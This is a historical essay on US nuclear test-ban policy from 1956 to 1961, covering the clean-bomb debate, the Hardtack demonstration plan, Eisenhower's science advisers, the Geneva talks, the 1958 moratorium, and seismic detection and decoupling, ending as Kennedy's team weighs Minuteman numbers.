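Strauss had announced progress towards cleaner bombs in July 1956, after a series of tests in the Pacific. The Joint Committee took up the idea the following spring. Senator Henry Jackson returned from Livermore impressed by what he called the "gleam in the scientists' eye" of making bombs "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Lawrence, Teller and Mills then testified to the committee, and Representative Sterling Cole, its former chairman, alerted Strauss that they would also see the president. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) describes a meeting that October at which Isidor Rabi criticised the three scientists' advice and Eisenhower said he had received them at the committee's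 request.

Strauss attended the meeting on 24 June. The scientists said they could already make a hydrogen bomb with about 95% less fallout, and that more development would make the remainder "essentially negligible". The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), an issue of its newsletter, took them to mean that this would require another four or five years of tests. Eisenhower was interested but worried about opinion abroad, and told them that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

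At the end of the meeting, Eisenhower suggested that the United States might share the clean bomb with "the other fellow". If clean bombs made war less terrible for bystanders, it was in America's interest for Soviet bombs to be clean as well. Eisenhower told reporters on 3 July that the scientists had agreed at once, saying that as soon as they had proved the weapon "we would want them to have it". But *Brotherhood of the Bomb* reports that outside the Oval Office Teller asked General Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that sharing would not be a good idea. Both accounts may be true, since the scientists could have agreed politely in the meeting before Teller reconsidered. Either way, Eisenhower continued to believe that the scientists wanted the Soviets to have the clean bomb.

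The AEC already knew of serious drawbacks to the clean bomb. Herbert York, Livermore's director, had calculated in October 1956 that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, and he sent the AEC another letter on the subject less than three weeks after the White House meeting. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos had warned that a cleaner bomb would inevitably be weaker, but Strauss ignored the warning. Livermore's clean design, Zuni, weighed six tons and the Los Alamos design, Navajo, weighed more than eight, so neither could go on the missiles then under development. Eisenhower's public remarks over the next ten days gave no sign that anyone had told him about the weight.

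### The offer in London

On 26 June Eisenhower told the press that within a few years the country would have "an absolutely clean bomb", with no fallout to injure civilians. *The New York Times* said that a 96% clean bomb changed the balance of power in favour of the free world. *The Washington Post* called it "great good news" but did not want it to hold up an agreement with Russia, while Nikita Khrushchev called the whole subject stupid.

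John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had also heard the scientists' appeal and remained sceptical. He wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on the test ban, and Eisenhower kept to it. At the next press conference, on 3 July, a reporter asked whether the administration had become less enthusiastic about disarmament. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), he answered that the political and psychological effects of an agreement were so great that the country should go ahead "even if you suffered some scientific disadvantage". He added that he had known by 25 May that the laboratories had cut fallout by at least 90%, that Strauss had assured him they would reach 95 or 96%, and that the only new information from the scientists' visit was the prospect of a completely clean bomb.

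In early July Stassen was offering in London, on behalf of the United States, to suspend tests for ten months. By late August the Western governments had raised this to two years, on the same conditions. The talks collapsed on 5 September. Stassen blamed the Soviet refusal to stop making material for bombs, while Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate, blamed the Western refusal to stop testing without a wider agreement. The Federation of American Scientists suggested several possible reasons for Moscow's harder line in August, including the Soviet missile test and Khrushchev's recent victory over his rivals, but did not mention the clean bomb.

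Eisenhower had meanwhile approved Hardtack, the next series of Pacific tests, on 9 August, as Strauss noted that day in a *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). He probably would have done so without the June meeting, because he had always intended to test until there was an agreement. He also questioned some of what the AEC told him. When Strauss argued that very large bombs were needed to make up for poor aim, Eisenhower pointed out that by the cube-root rule a 40-megaton bomb would do only about 50 percent more damage than a 10-megaton one.

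### The demonstration shot

At the 3 July press conference, Eisenhower also promised that if testing continued, he would invite any country to send up instruments and measure the fallout itself. Stassen had earlier suggested an "open" test of this kind to Lawrence's task force. In September the AEC and the Pentagon announced that United Nations observers would watch one of the Hardtack explosions, and the AEC's staff then had to work out what the observers could safely see.

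The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957) sets out the choices. The most convincing method was to measure both the total yield and the fission yield of a single bomb. Observers could get the total yield by filming the growth of the fireball. To get the fission yield, technicians would put a known quantity of a tracer on the bomb and fly aircraft through the cloud to collect samples. A sample with a billionth of the tracer would hold roughly a billionth of the fission products, so a chemist could calculate the full amount. But the Soviet Union would collect debris from the same cloud far downwind, and with that debris and both yields it could learn a good deal about the bomb's design.

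The alternative was to explode a clean bomb and a standard one of similar size, fire about a dozen rockets through each cloud, and compare the radioactivity. This would disclose less but cost about a million dollars and persuade fewer people. Mills wanted to order the rockets at once. Alvin Graves and William Ogle at Los Alamos replied with three options, listed "in inverse order to our best advice": accept the loss of secrets, use a less convincing method, or, as their preferred course, prolong talks with the United Nations until Hardtack was over.

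The laboratories also feared that the bomb might not work properly. If the fusion fuel burned poorly, most of the reduced yield would come from the fission primary, and the observers would measure a dirty bomb. AEC staff worried that even a successful explosion might "unduly awe rather than mollify" its audience. By November 1957 Eisenhower was willing to cancel if someone could find a graceful way out, but the AEC's staff found none.

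Lawrence, Teller and Mills kept pressing for the demonstration, which is good evidence that they believed in the weapon. On 14 February 1958 they telephoned General Starbird at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and Teller suggested giving the observers samples to take home. Starbird objected that this would reveal too much and let the Soviet Union announce that its samples were dirty. The AEC's *U.N. Observer Program for Hardtack* (1958) describes the resulting plan, in which about 15 observers and 15 journalists would fly back with the samples to Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley and watch American chemists analyse them.

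The commissioners split two to two over the demonstration of a clean bomb on 26 February, with Strauss absent but in favour. The next day a memorandum to Strauss, *Demonstration Clean Shot in Hardtack* (1958), warned him that the laboratories, "particularly Los Alamos", thought the exercise a waste of time. Eisenhower nevertheless announced the demonstration on 26 March, but on 26 July the State Department announced that he had cancelled it. According to Meade, he did so because few countries were interested and because Los Alamos and the Defense Department argued that letting foreign scientists handle the debris would amount to giving away nuclear secrets.

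A successful demonstration would have proved less about a bomb used in war than the public might have thought. Livermore planned to set off the ten-ton device on a barge, inside shields of lead and borated paraffin that would keep stray neutrons from making the lagoon radioactive. Measurements could have confirmed that fission supplied only a small share of the yield, but a bomber could not have carried that shielding to a target along with the bomb.

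### Teller's public case and the replies

Teller and Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who consulted for Livermore, published "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests" in *Life* on 10 February 1958 and a book, *Our Nuclear Future*, the same year. They argued that worldwide fallout from tests was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight, and that stopping tests would leave the United States with dirty weapons when it could have clean ones.

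Teller's best argument was that a government that might have to fight with nuclear weapons had a duty to make them as discriminating as possible. If American fallout killed an ally's people, the alliance might not survive, and a threat to use weapons that would poison friendly countries was hard to believe. On this view, a test ban would preserve the most indiscriminate weapons of the period. Advocates of testing could also point out that fallout could be limited without banning all tests. A proposal of 30 July 1958, printed by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1958), would have allowed each side one megaton of fission fallout a year beyond its test sites. At 4% fission, that limit would have allowed 25 megatons of explosions. The proposal also suggested banning such fallout altogether while allowing underground tests.

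Pauling debated Teller on television in San Francisco ten days after the *Life* article appeared. They disagreed about how dangerous low doses were, and they also measured the harm differently. Teller compared the risk to one person with the risks of everyday life, while Pauling added up the harm across the world's population and its descendants. Hardly anyone would notice a 1-in-100,000 risk of death in their own life, but it would kill almost 30,000 of the nearly three billion people then alive. Scientists did not know the true figure, and some thought that doses this low might do no harm.

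Other scientists did not think cleaner bombs justified further testing. In July 1957 the Los Alamos chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, with more than 50 members, sent Eisenhower a statement regretting that people could take the three scientists' views as "an oblique attack" on the American proposals in London. The chapter accepted that the country had to keep testing while there was no agreement, but it thought reducing the risk of war mattered far more than any improvement in weapons, and that inspected limits on testing might be a useful first step. Teller could not dismiss the members as ignorant of the subject, because they worked at a weapons laboratory.

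Thomas Murray, who had helped to found Livermore, proposed a different kind of limit in *Life* in May 1957, shortly before he left the AEC. He wrote that the country should stop testing multi-megaton bombs because indiscriminate force was unjust. He also wanted to speed up tests of small weapons. His proposal addressed much of Teller's moral argument without relying on a bomb that nobody could yet put on a missile.

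Livermore's other work makes Teller's case for testing look less disinterested. The laboratory's most important project was the Polaris warhead, which was far from clean, and in the spring of 1958 Teller worried that Hardtack would be halted before Livermore could test it. After Mills died in a helicopter crash in the Pacific that April, Teller asked Mills's widow to write to Eisenhower in support of finishing the series. She gave a newspaper interview at Teller's request but refused to appear on Kate Smith's television show, which she thought undignified. Fear of fallout was the main reason the public wanted testing to stop, and Teller clearly wanted clean bombs, but much of the testing he defended was for other weapons.

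Clinton Anderson, a Democratic senator on the Joint Committee, made a similar complaint on television, saying that if the AEC really believed Strauss's statements it would hold some clean bomb tests. Strauss in effect called him a liar, and on 5 May Anderson told the Senate that Strauss was "the modern apostle of McCarthyism". According to Meade, Hardtack did include clean versions of several devices, but without the observers nobody outside the government could check the results.

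### How much the meeting changed

The June meeting gave Eisenhower a humane reason to keep testing while he waited for an agreement, as he had already intended, but it did not change the American position in London. The meeting also made him seem less committed to his offer. When a reporter raised this at a press conference the following week, he said the offer still stood.

The clean bomb may have helped delay a halt to testing in the spring of 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that the administration considered having the president announce a test suspension that March, then dropped the idea. Eisenhower announced the clean bomb demonstration instead. The AEC and the Pentagon opposed a suspension for many reasons, so the outcome can't be attributed to Lawrence and Teller alone, but they had given the president an attractive alternative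 to offer. But on 22 August, four days after the last Hardtack explosion and less than a month after the demonstration was cancelled, Eisenhower wrote to Bradbury that the United States would suspend its tests for a year.

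## The President's science advisers and the testing moratorium, 1957–1960

Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe had both objected to the hydrogen bomb and testified for Oppenheimer. By the spring of 1958 they were advising the White House, and that August President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests, as they had recommended. Rabi and Bethe had less success afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn without a treaty, and still had none when Eisenhower left office in January 1961.

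### Rabi at the White House

Eisenhower was already more willing to stop testing than the AEC was. On 9 August 1957 he told the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that he wanted to offer the Soviet Union a 24-month suspension, although the AEC wanted no more than 12 months. Strauss warned that the weapons laboratories would suffer. Eisenhower thought this too pessimistic, and Strauss recorded him as saying that there had been enough "public policy making by scientists".

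Rabi may have contributed to this impatience, but the evidence is indirect. He had known Eisenhower since the late 1940s, when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University and Rabi taught physics there. He also chaired the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman had set up in 1951 within the Office of Defense Mobilization. Goodpaster recorded that Eisenhower praised the committee's contribution when it met him in March 1957. Strauss did not note which scientists Eisenhower was tired of in August. Lawrence and Teller are the most likely, since they had argued for testing in the Oval Office six weeks before.

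Rabi argued the opposite at a meeting on 29 October. Gordon Gray, who had chaired the board that voted against Oppenheimer in 1954 and now ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, opened the meeting by explaining that Rabi had findings to present. Strauss also attended, along with Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, and General Andrew Goodpaster, who took the notes.

Rabi began with missile defence. His committee believed that the warhead on the coming Soviet ICBM would have the same weakness as early American warheads. If the United States exploded a 100-kiloton weapon within several miles of it, at an altitude above 100,000 feet, the Soviet warhead would go off too early and with little force. Rabi wanted work on such a defence to start at once, mainly to protect the bomber bases, with long-range radars at about $10 million a site. But if the Soviets kept testing,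 he said, they seemed certain to discover the feature they lacked. The committee therefore wanted the government to consider stopping tests immediately.

Eisenhower objected that this would be a complete and sudden reversal, and that Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, had already proposed an early halt and been turned down. Rabi called it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped before the latest Soviet series, which had included a thermonuclear warhead. He said more tests would improve American weapons, but the Soviets would catch up in relative terms. Eisenhower answered that he had often said the same, and that a country that was ahead should agree to stop to freeze its advantage. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions and pointed out that the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Goodpaster asked how anyone could be sure that the Soviets were not testing undetected.

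Rabi then told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. Eisenhower replied that he thought them eminent in their field, and everyone agreed. When he asked whether the various groups of scientists respected one another, Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Eisenhower also said that delay in building the hydrogen bomb, a project Rabi had opposed in 1949, could have been fatal.

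At the end, Rabi made clear that his committee was recommending action against the ICBM but asking the government only to study a test halt. Eisenhower wanted the rival scientists to meet and try to settle their differences, and he planned to warn the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, of what might be coming. The argument about the Soviet warhead was fragile because it rested on a guess about a secret design and would fail once Soviet designers found the fault. Rabi's broader point, that testing helped the side that was behind, did not depend on that argument.

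### Killian and the new committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October and a much heavier satellite a month later. Many Americans feared that Soviet science had overtaken their own. In November Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of MIT, his special assistant for science and technology. Killian had led the 1955 panel on surprise attack and already had Eisenhower's confidence. Time's *Turnabout* reported that he would join the small group of advisers, including Dulles, who could see the president immediately.

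Later that month Eisenhower moved Rabi's committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). According to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee*, the members chose Killian as their chairman. The American Institute of Physics lists Rabi and Bethe among the members, along with Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, and Herbert York of Livermore.

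Most of PSAC's work was unrelated to restraint. In a summary of its first eighteen months, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed studies of missile warning, solid rocket fuel, submarine hunting and biological weapons. It opposed cancelling the Titan missile and pressed for vigorous development of solid-fuelled missiles. It also prompted the study behind Argus, a set of very high-altitude nuclear explosions in August and September 1958 that tested whether electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field could have a military use. Eisenhower and the Pentagon therefore had many reasons to value these advisers. The committee also gave discouraging advice, as when one panel reported that nobody could yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements.

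### The Bethe panel

The dispute over testing reached the National Security Council on 6 January 1958. Stassen wanted a two-year halt with 8 to 12 monitoring sites in each country, and the AEC and the Joint Chiefs opposed him. Eisenhower complained that the experts disagreed. Teller had written in *Foreign Affairs* that inspection could not be relied on, while Rabi was urging a halt with adequate inspection. Stassen sided with Rabi and Strauss with Teller. PSAC's disarmament panel had just suggested studying what each side would lose by stopping and whether anyone could monitor a halt, and Eisenhower ordered the study.

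Bethe chaired the group that did it. The other nine members, named in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department collection of documents, came from the agencies with a stake in the answer:

| Organisation | Members |
|---|---|
| Livermore | Harold Brown |
| Los Alamos | Carson Mark, Roderick Spence |
| AEC | Alfred Starbird |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Herbert Loper |
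| Air Force | Richard Coiner, Lester Woodward |
| Air Force office for detecting foreign tests | Doyle Northrup |
| CIA | Herbert Scoville |

At the end of March, the panel agreed in its *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, that a practical system could detect and identify Soviet and Chinese explosions, except for some small underground ones. The system would need about 70 stations inside the two countries, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and occasional flights overhead. The stations would take about two years to become fully operational.

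Earthquakes caused most of the difficulty in monitoring. The Soviet Union and China had some 2,500 earth tremors a year above a certain size, which the government has kept secret. Good stations could identify about 88% of them as earthquakes, which left about 300 that might have been bombs. If the monitors considered only the larger tremors, the doubtful cases fell to about 35. To settle each one, inspectors had to find the spot and drill for radioactive debris. The panel also warned that the surrounding material could weaken an explosion's signal, so a large bomb might resemble a small one.

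The members expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon after that summer's Hardtack tests, but they thought the Soviets would by then have warheads for most of their major needs. American designers still wanted better light thermonuclear warheads for Polaris and anti-missile missiles, and could get them only by testing. If both countries kept testing indefinitely, both would approach the practical limit in each class, and the Soviet Union would probably improve faster because it had further to go.

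The panel agreed on figures that could be used to argue for or against a test halt, which nobody had managed before. Its members could not agree on whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. The *Summary of Print Volume III* of *Foreign Relations of the United States* says the group supported a suspension, but the group's own report contradicts this.

### Puerto Rico and Dulles

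On 24 March, without waiting for the panel, Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year testing halt after Hardtack, because American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to announce its own within days. According to Dulles's notes, published by the Office of the Historian, the proposal was strongly opposed by Strauss, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Twining's suggestion that the allies might think the Americans were frightened particularly impressed Dulles, and he dropped the idea. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* notes that Strauss telephoned the White House the next day to say that Dulles now agreed with him.

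The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests at the end of March, having just finished an intense series. Eisenhower replied to Nikita Khrushchev on 8 April, offering joint technical work on inspection. The *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States describes his telephone call with Dulles that morning, in which they agreed that supervision in any field would be a step forward.

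PSAC met at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April to decide what the Bethe panel's findings meant. Its members concluded that a halt would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, and that the country could not keep its lead any other way. They wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack. The panel had been unable to say this, probably because most of its members answered to the AEC or the armed services. PSAC's members had more freedom, and several had already favored a halt.

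Killian defended the conclusion on 26 April, when Dulles gathered four elder statesmen to advise him on disarmament. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) contains a record of the arguments. Strauss called testing a false issue because the danger was nuclear war. He said a freeze would leave the Soviets with proven warheads of up to four megatons and the United States without defensive ones, which would have to be clean because they would explode over Americans and their allies. Killian answered that PSAC had checked this and that firing every warhead in the planned missile defence would not raise radiation to a dangerous level. He questioned whether marginal improvements and cleaner bombs justified five more years of testing. Quarles thought a lead in warheads mattered less than it seemed because the two countries needed different weapons.

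Killian also wanted to act quickly because PSAC feared that the Soviet Union, which was ahead in ballistic missiles, would soon propose a ban on testing them. The United States led in nuclear weapons, and PSAC was willing to stop nuclear tests but wanted missile tests to continue. A prompt halt to nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to tie the two together.

Dulles feared that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain within a few years if it did nothing to show that it wanted fewer arms, and he asked whether more refined weapons were worth moral isolation. By the end of the meeting he was again suggesting that testing stop for 12, 18 or 24 months. Robert Lovett, the former secretary of defense, doubted that the Russians would accept real inspection. Strauss predicted that they would bargain the 70 stations down to 50, then 25, then 10. John McCloy, another of the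 elder statesmen, thought even 10 would be worth having.

### From Geneva to the moratorium

Khrushchev accepted the offer of technical talks, and on 1 July scientists from both sides met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. James Fisk, a Bell Laboratories executive who sat on PSAC, led the American delegation, with Bacher and Ernest Lawrence as his senior colleagues. Lawrence was a surprising choice, since a year earlier he had urged Eisenhower to keep testing. But he had also led Stassen's task force on inspection, and he agreed to help design a monitoring system despite his chronic colitis. He fell seriously ill in Geneva, flew home and died in California on 27 August, aged 57.

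The conference considered a network of 650 stations, which would detect and identify explosions down to one kiloton, and a network of 170, which would do so with 90% reliability down to five kilotons and less reliably below that. The experts chose a network close to the smaller one and signed their report on 21 August. They also agreed that inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, but not on who would decide when to send them.

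On 30 July John McCone, a businessman who had just replaced Strauss as chairman of the AEC, gave Dulles a message from Teller and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby. The two men proposed limiting fallout instead of tests. In the message, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States (1958), they warned that public opinion might otherwise force the country to stop testing altogether. They added that the Soviets could hide tests below five kilotons and might already know how to hide larger ones.

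Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy, sent Killian a State Department plan to suspend testing for three years. With *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*, he enclosed his staff's objections to the alternative, a fallout limit. They argued that it would look like a retreat, let Moscow escape inspection and do nothing to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Killian carefully avoided taking sides in his reply. He explained which plan suited which aim and said that the choice belonged to the president.

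Killian's office was less neutral in private. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for Killian, sent the White House a list of the main arguments for a halt to testing. The list, in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, began with American military superiority and came to fallout only near the end. The memorandum also stated that recent calculations had made muffling an underground explosion look harder than before.

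When the agencies met in early August, Dulles said that a refusal to act would mean going it alone as a militaristic nation. Killian admitted that he had at first agreed with the AEC's plan, but that the Geneva talks had changed his mind. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the talks had affected Quarles in the same way. He found the fallout limit rational, but thought the United States had given up that option by going to Geneva, which implied that it would stop testing if the experts could agree on inspection. The government had been careful to tell Moscow that the talks committed it to nothing, but in practice the talks, which PSAC's members had led, made a refusal much more awkward.

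On 22 August, Eisenhower announced a one-year suspension of testing, to begin on 31 October together with treaty negotiations (Ogle, 1985, *After the Test Moratorium*). This left the laboratories ten weeks to test. Eisenhower had expected this, and had told Dulles in July that he was inclined to let the AEC add any tests it really needed to the current series (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). The AEC used the time for a second series, Hardtack II, in Nevada. The Soviet Union also resumed testing that autumn and fired its last shots in the first days of November. Neither country tested again until September 1961.

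### How to hide an explosion

A seismograph can sometimes distinguish a bomb from an earthquake by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so every station should register a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground towards some stations and pulling it away from others. If the signal is weak, the ground's ordinary trembling hides the first movement.

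The Geneva experts had data from only one deep underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of September 1957, as McCone pointed out in August. Hardtack II supplied several more, and their signals were weaker and harder to read than the experts had assumed. The 170-station network was therefore reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. The AEC had hurried to carry out these tests before the halt, and they produced the best argument against making it permanent.

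On 5 January 1959, PSAC published findings that the detection system was less sensitive than expected. Killian then asked a panel led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to improve it. The panel found that better instruments could restore most of the lost sensitivity. By then, however, Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who had written with Teller in defence of testing, had worked out how a country might muffle a nuclear explosion by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity.

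A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and melts the rock around it and pushes outward hard enough to send out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the energy heats the gas inside, and the pressure spreads over the whole wall. If the rock can withstand this pressure, the wall flexes and springs back, and most of the seismic signal never forms. Latter calculated that the method could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

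To muffle an underground explosion, a hole needs a volume proportional to the bomb's yield, because the pressure depends on the energy divided by the volume. A one-kiloton bomb about 900 metres down in salt needs a spherical hole roughly 25 metres in radius. A 20-kiloton bomb needs 20 times the volume, or a radius of nearly 70 metres. The builders would have to secretly remove more than a million cubic metres of salt. Nobody had tried it, but Bethe checked the theory, accepted it, and had the awkward task of explaining it to the Soviet scientists in Geneva late in 1959.

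In the spring of 1959, Killian told the president in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that concealment could weaken a signal tenfold or more, and that without further tests nobody could say how well the Geneva system would work underground. He argued that no inspection system would be perfect. It could at most make cheating costly and uncertain, and American intelligence would have to cover what inspection missed. CIA analysts had made a similar judgement in 1958, when they expected the Soviets to find an excuse to denounce an agreement openly if cheating carried a substantial risk.

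Critics could fairly reply that this standard was lower than the one the advisers had offered a year before. Killian himself now suggested settling for a ban on atmospheric tests and adding underground tests when detection improved. Libby and Teller had proposed something similar in July 1958, but they wanted to protect testing from public pressure, while Killian wanted a monitored treaty that could be expanded into a full ban.

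### Teller's complaint

On 10 December 1958 Teller called on Strauss, who had left the AEC that summer. Strauss (1958) wrote that day in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that Teller was convinced the Geneva negotiations would end in an agreement that seriously harmed the United States. Teller had warned in July that the delegation misunderstood underground detection, and he thought Hardtack II had proved him right. The delegation had disregarded a memorandum he sent to Geneva. He blamed Rabi, Bethe and Bacher, saying that the same men had fought the hydrogen bomb and that their advice had been "invariably wrong".

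Teller wanted to make a public statement and was prepared to resign from Livermore if the AEC asked him to. Strauss suggested writing to Eisenhower instead. Teller feared that the White House staff would pass the letter to Killian, and that the president would hear nothing of it or get only a brief, disparaging version. Strauss, remembering what Rabi had said about Teller and Lawrence the year before, thought Teller was probably right and advised him to send the letter through Goodpaster. One of Strauss's aides, who was also there, said gloomily that McCone had given up the fight and that the AEC's staff had surrendered to the State Department.

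This was a reversal for Teller. In 1952 he had bypassed the AEC through the Pentagon and Congress, and in June 1957 he had reached the Oval Office through the Joint Committee. Now a White House office stood between him and the president, and people he regarded as opponents advised it. But he still ran one of the two weapons laboratories and had access to the administration. He was on his way to see Vice President Nixon that afternoon, and Foreign Relations of the United States lists conversations that Eisenhower held with him and Norris Bradbury about detecting tests.

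He was right about the seismic evidence, though his wider charge was unfair. Bethe had helped build the hydrogen bomb once it looked feasible, and the Bethe panel had warned in March 1958 that the ground might weaken a bomb's signal.

### Kistiakowsky and the stalled treaty

Early in 1959 Eisenhower still wanted a full ban. But McCone now favoured stopping only atmospheric tests, and Dulles put the chance that Moscow would accept proper controls at less than one in a hundred. The Soviets were demanding a veto over inspections. In April Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, told the American delegation to seek a complete ban if the Soviets dropped the veto and accepted enough inspections, and otherwise to try for a ban in stages.

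George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, succeeded Killian that July. He had made explosives for the wartime bomb, served on von Neumann's missile committee and chaired PSAC's missile panel, so the armed services could not easily call him naive about weapons. In November he told Eisenhower that a new technical review had found no immediate need to resume testing, though further tests would bring valuable long-term progress. Whether to continue the suspension was therefore a matter of political judgement, he said, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Eisenhower, who sounded tired of the subject, said he was getting the impression that nuclear disarmament was impossible and that the country probably had to keep improving its weapons.

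At the end of December Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not do so. In February 1960 his government proposed a treaty that would exempt underground explosions below about 20 kilotons, which were too small to identify. The Soviet Union accepted in March on condition that both sides also stopped the smaller tests voluntarily, and Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed to a limited pause while scientists worked on detection. The two sides were closer to an agreement than they had ever been, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Two weeks later the Paris summit, which might have settled the number of inspections, broke up.

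As the talks went on, the argument turned to research on seismic detection. Under Project Vela, the United States wanted to set off nuclear devices underground to improve detection, and it had to convince the Soviets that these were not weapons tests. In a presentation that Herter passed to the AEC (*Letter From Herter to McCone*), PSAC told Eisenhower that research would never remove the political choice, because there would always be some size below which nobody could tell a bomb from an earthquake. PSAC recommended letting Soviet inspectors examine obsolete American devices. If that failed, it wanted the programme to use only chemical explosives.

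The President's science advisers were equally wary of Plowshare, the AEC's plan to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, which Teller championed. The most useful devices for it were advanced hydrogen bombs that the United States could not show to the Soviets. A treaty that allowed unrestricted nuclear digging would also let anyone develop weapons. PSAC thought Plowshare's backers might oversell it, as others had oversold the nuclear aeroplane.

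The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy obstructed inspection. Its members supported opening the old devices on a Friday in June 1960 but had changed their minds by Monday, because they feared that voters would think the Russians were getting something for nothing. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records Eisenhower complaining at a July meeting about the "crazy law" that gave the committee so much power. He agreed to offer the Soviets mutual inspection and then, if they refused, inspection of the American devices alone. If they rejected both, the United States would go ahead with its nuclear research shots, against PSAC's advice. Nixon, who was running for president, wanted the shots in September or October. Eisenhower conducted none of them and left the treaty to his successor.

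### Why Eisenhower listened

The advisers' technical judgement was not good enough to explain their success. They were probably right that the United States led in warheads and that continued testing would help the Soviets more. They were too confident about detection, and Keeny's paper of August 1958 proved wrong about muffling within months. If Eisenhower had rewarded accuracy, Teller should have gained ground in 1959. He gained some, since the Americans narrowed their proposals, but Eisenhower kept both the moratorium and the advisers who had recommended it.

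The advisers' way of arguing helped them more. In 1949 Rabi had called the hydrogen bomb an evil thing, and Senator McMahon had complained that scientists were straying into morals. In 1957 Rabi talked about preserving an American lead, and PSAC presented a test halt as a technical advantage. This did not persuade Strauss, Quarles or the Joint Chiefs, but it let Dulles and Eisenhower, who were worried about foreign opinion, answer them in military terms. The argument seems to have been sincere, since PSAC applied the same reasoning to missile tests and opposed banning them. But it was an awkward basis for a treaty, because the more a halt preserved an American lead, the worse the bargain was for Moscow.

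Above all, Eisenhower already wanted to stop testing. He had privately told Strauss in 1956 that the country could accept a ban, and Dulles proposed a halt in March 1958, before PSAC had taken a position. A president who wanted more tests could have ignored Rabi. But Eisenhower had lacked someone of standing who could dispute the AEC's claims about what the laboratories needed. No scientist attended the March meeting where Strauss, Quarles and Twining defeated Dulles's proposal. Killian attended the meetings in April and August, and the proposal survived. By August the Soviet Union had stopped testing, Strauss had left the AEC and Hardtack was nearly over, so Killian and PSAC can take only part of the credit.

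## Kennedy's advisers and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1961–1963

President Kennedy inherited the unfinished test ban talks in January 1961 and chose Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who wanted them to succeed, as his science adviser. Wiesner also wanted a much smaller missile force than the Pentagon did. Within about fifteen months he had lost the arguments over missile numbers and atmospheric testing. In 1963 the United States signed the treaty, which ended its atmospheric tests and the fallout from them. The laboratories could still test underground, and they were soon testing more often than they had in the 1950s.

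### What Wiesner wanted

Like Kistiakowsky, Wiesner had helped build the forces he now wanted to limit. He had worked on air defence and served on von Neumann's missile committee. The National Archives (2023) also lists him as a member of PSAC from 1957 and technical director of the Gaither Panel, a White House study of civil defence. In 1958 he became involved with Pugwash, a group that brought Western scientists together with scientists from Communist countries. In February 1961 he took three years' leave from MIT to advise Kennedy and chair PSAC.

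In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner said his weapons work had convinced him that nuclear weapons had no military use except to stop someone else from using theirs. He thought one or two hundred missiles sure to survive an attack would be enough, because neither country had many more than a hundred cities worth a megaton bomb. He also expected the Soviet Union to match any number the United States built, so he thought Washington should choose its number based on how many missiles it wanted the Soviets to have. Wiesner believed Kennedy liked him because Kennedy also opposed nuclear weapons.

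### A thousand Minutemen

Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. Soon after the inauguration, Wiesner and Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, told him the gap did not exist, and Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, said much the same to reporters. The administration still had to decide how many Minuteman missiles to build.

| Proposal | Minuteman missiles |
|---|---|
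| Eisenhower's last goal, January 1961 | 540 by mid-1964 |
| Wiesner, later joined by Kaysen | 200, then 400 |
| McNamara, autumn 1961 | 1,000 by mid-1967 |
| The armed services, autumn 1961 | 2,600 by mid-1967 |

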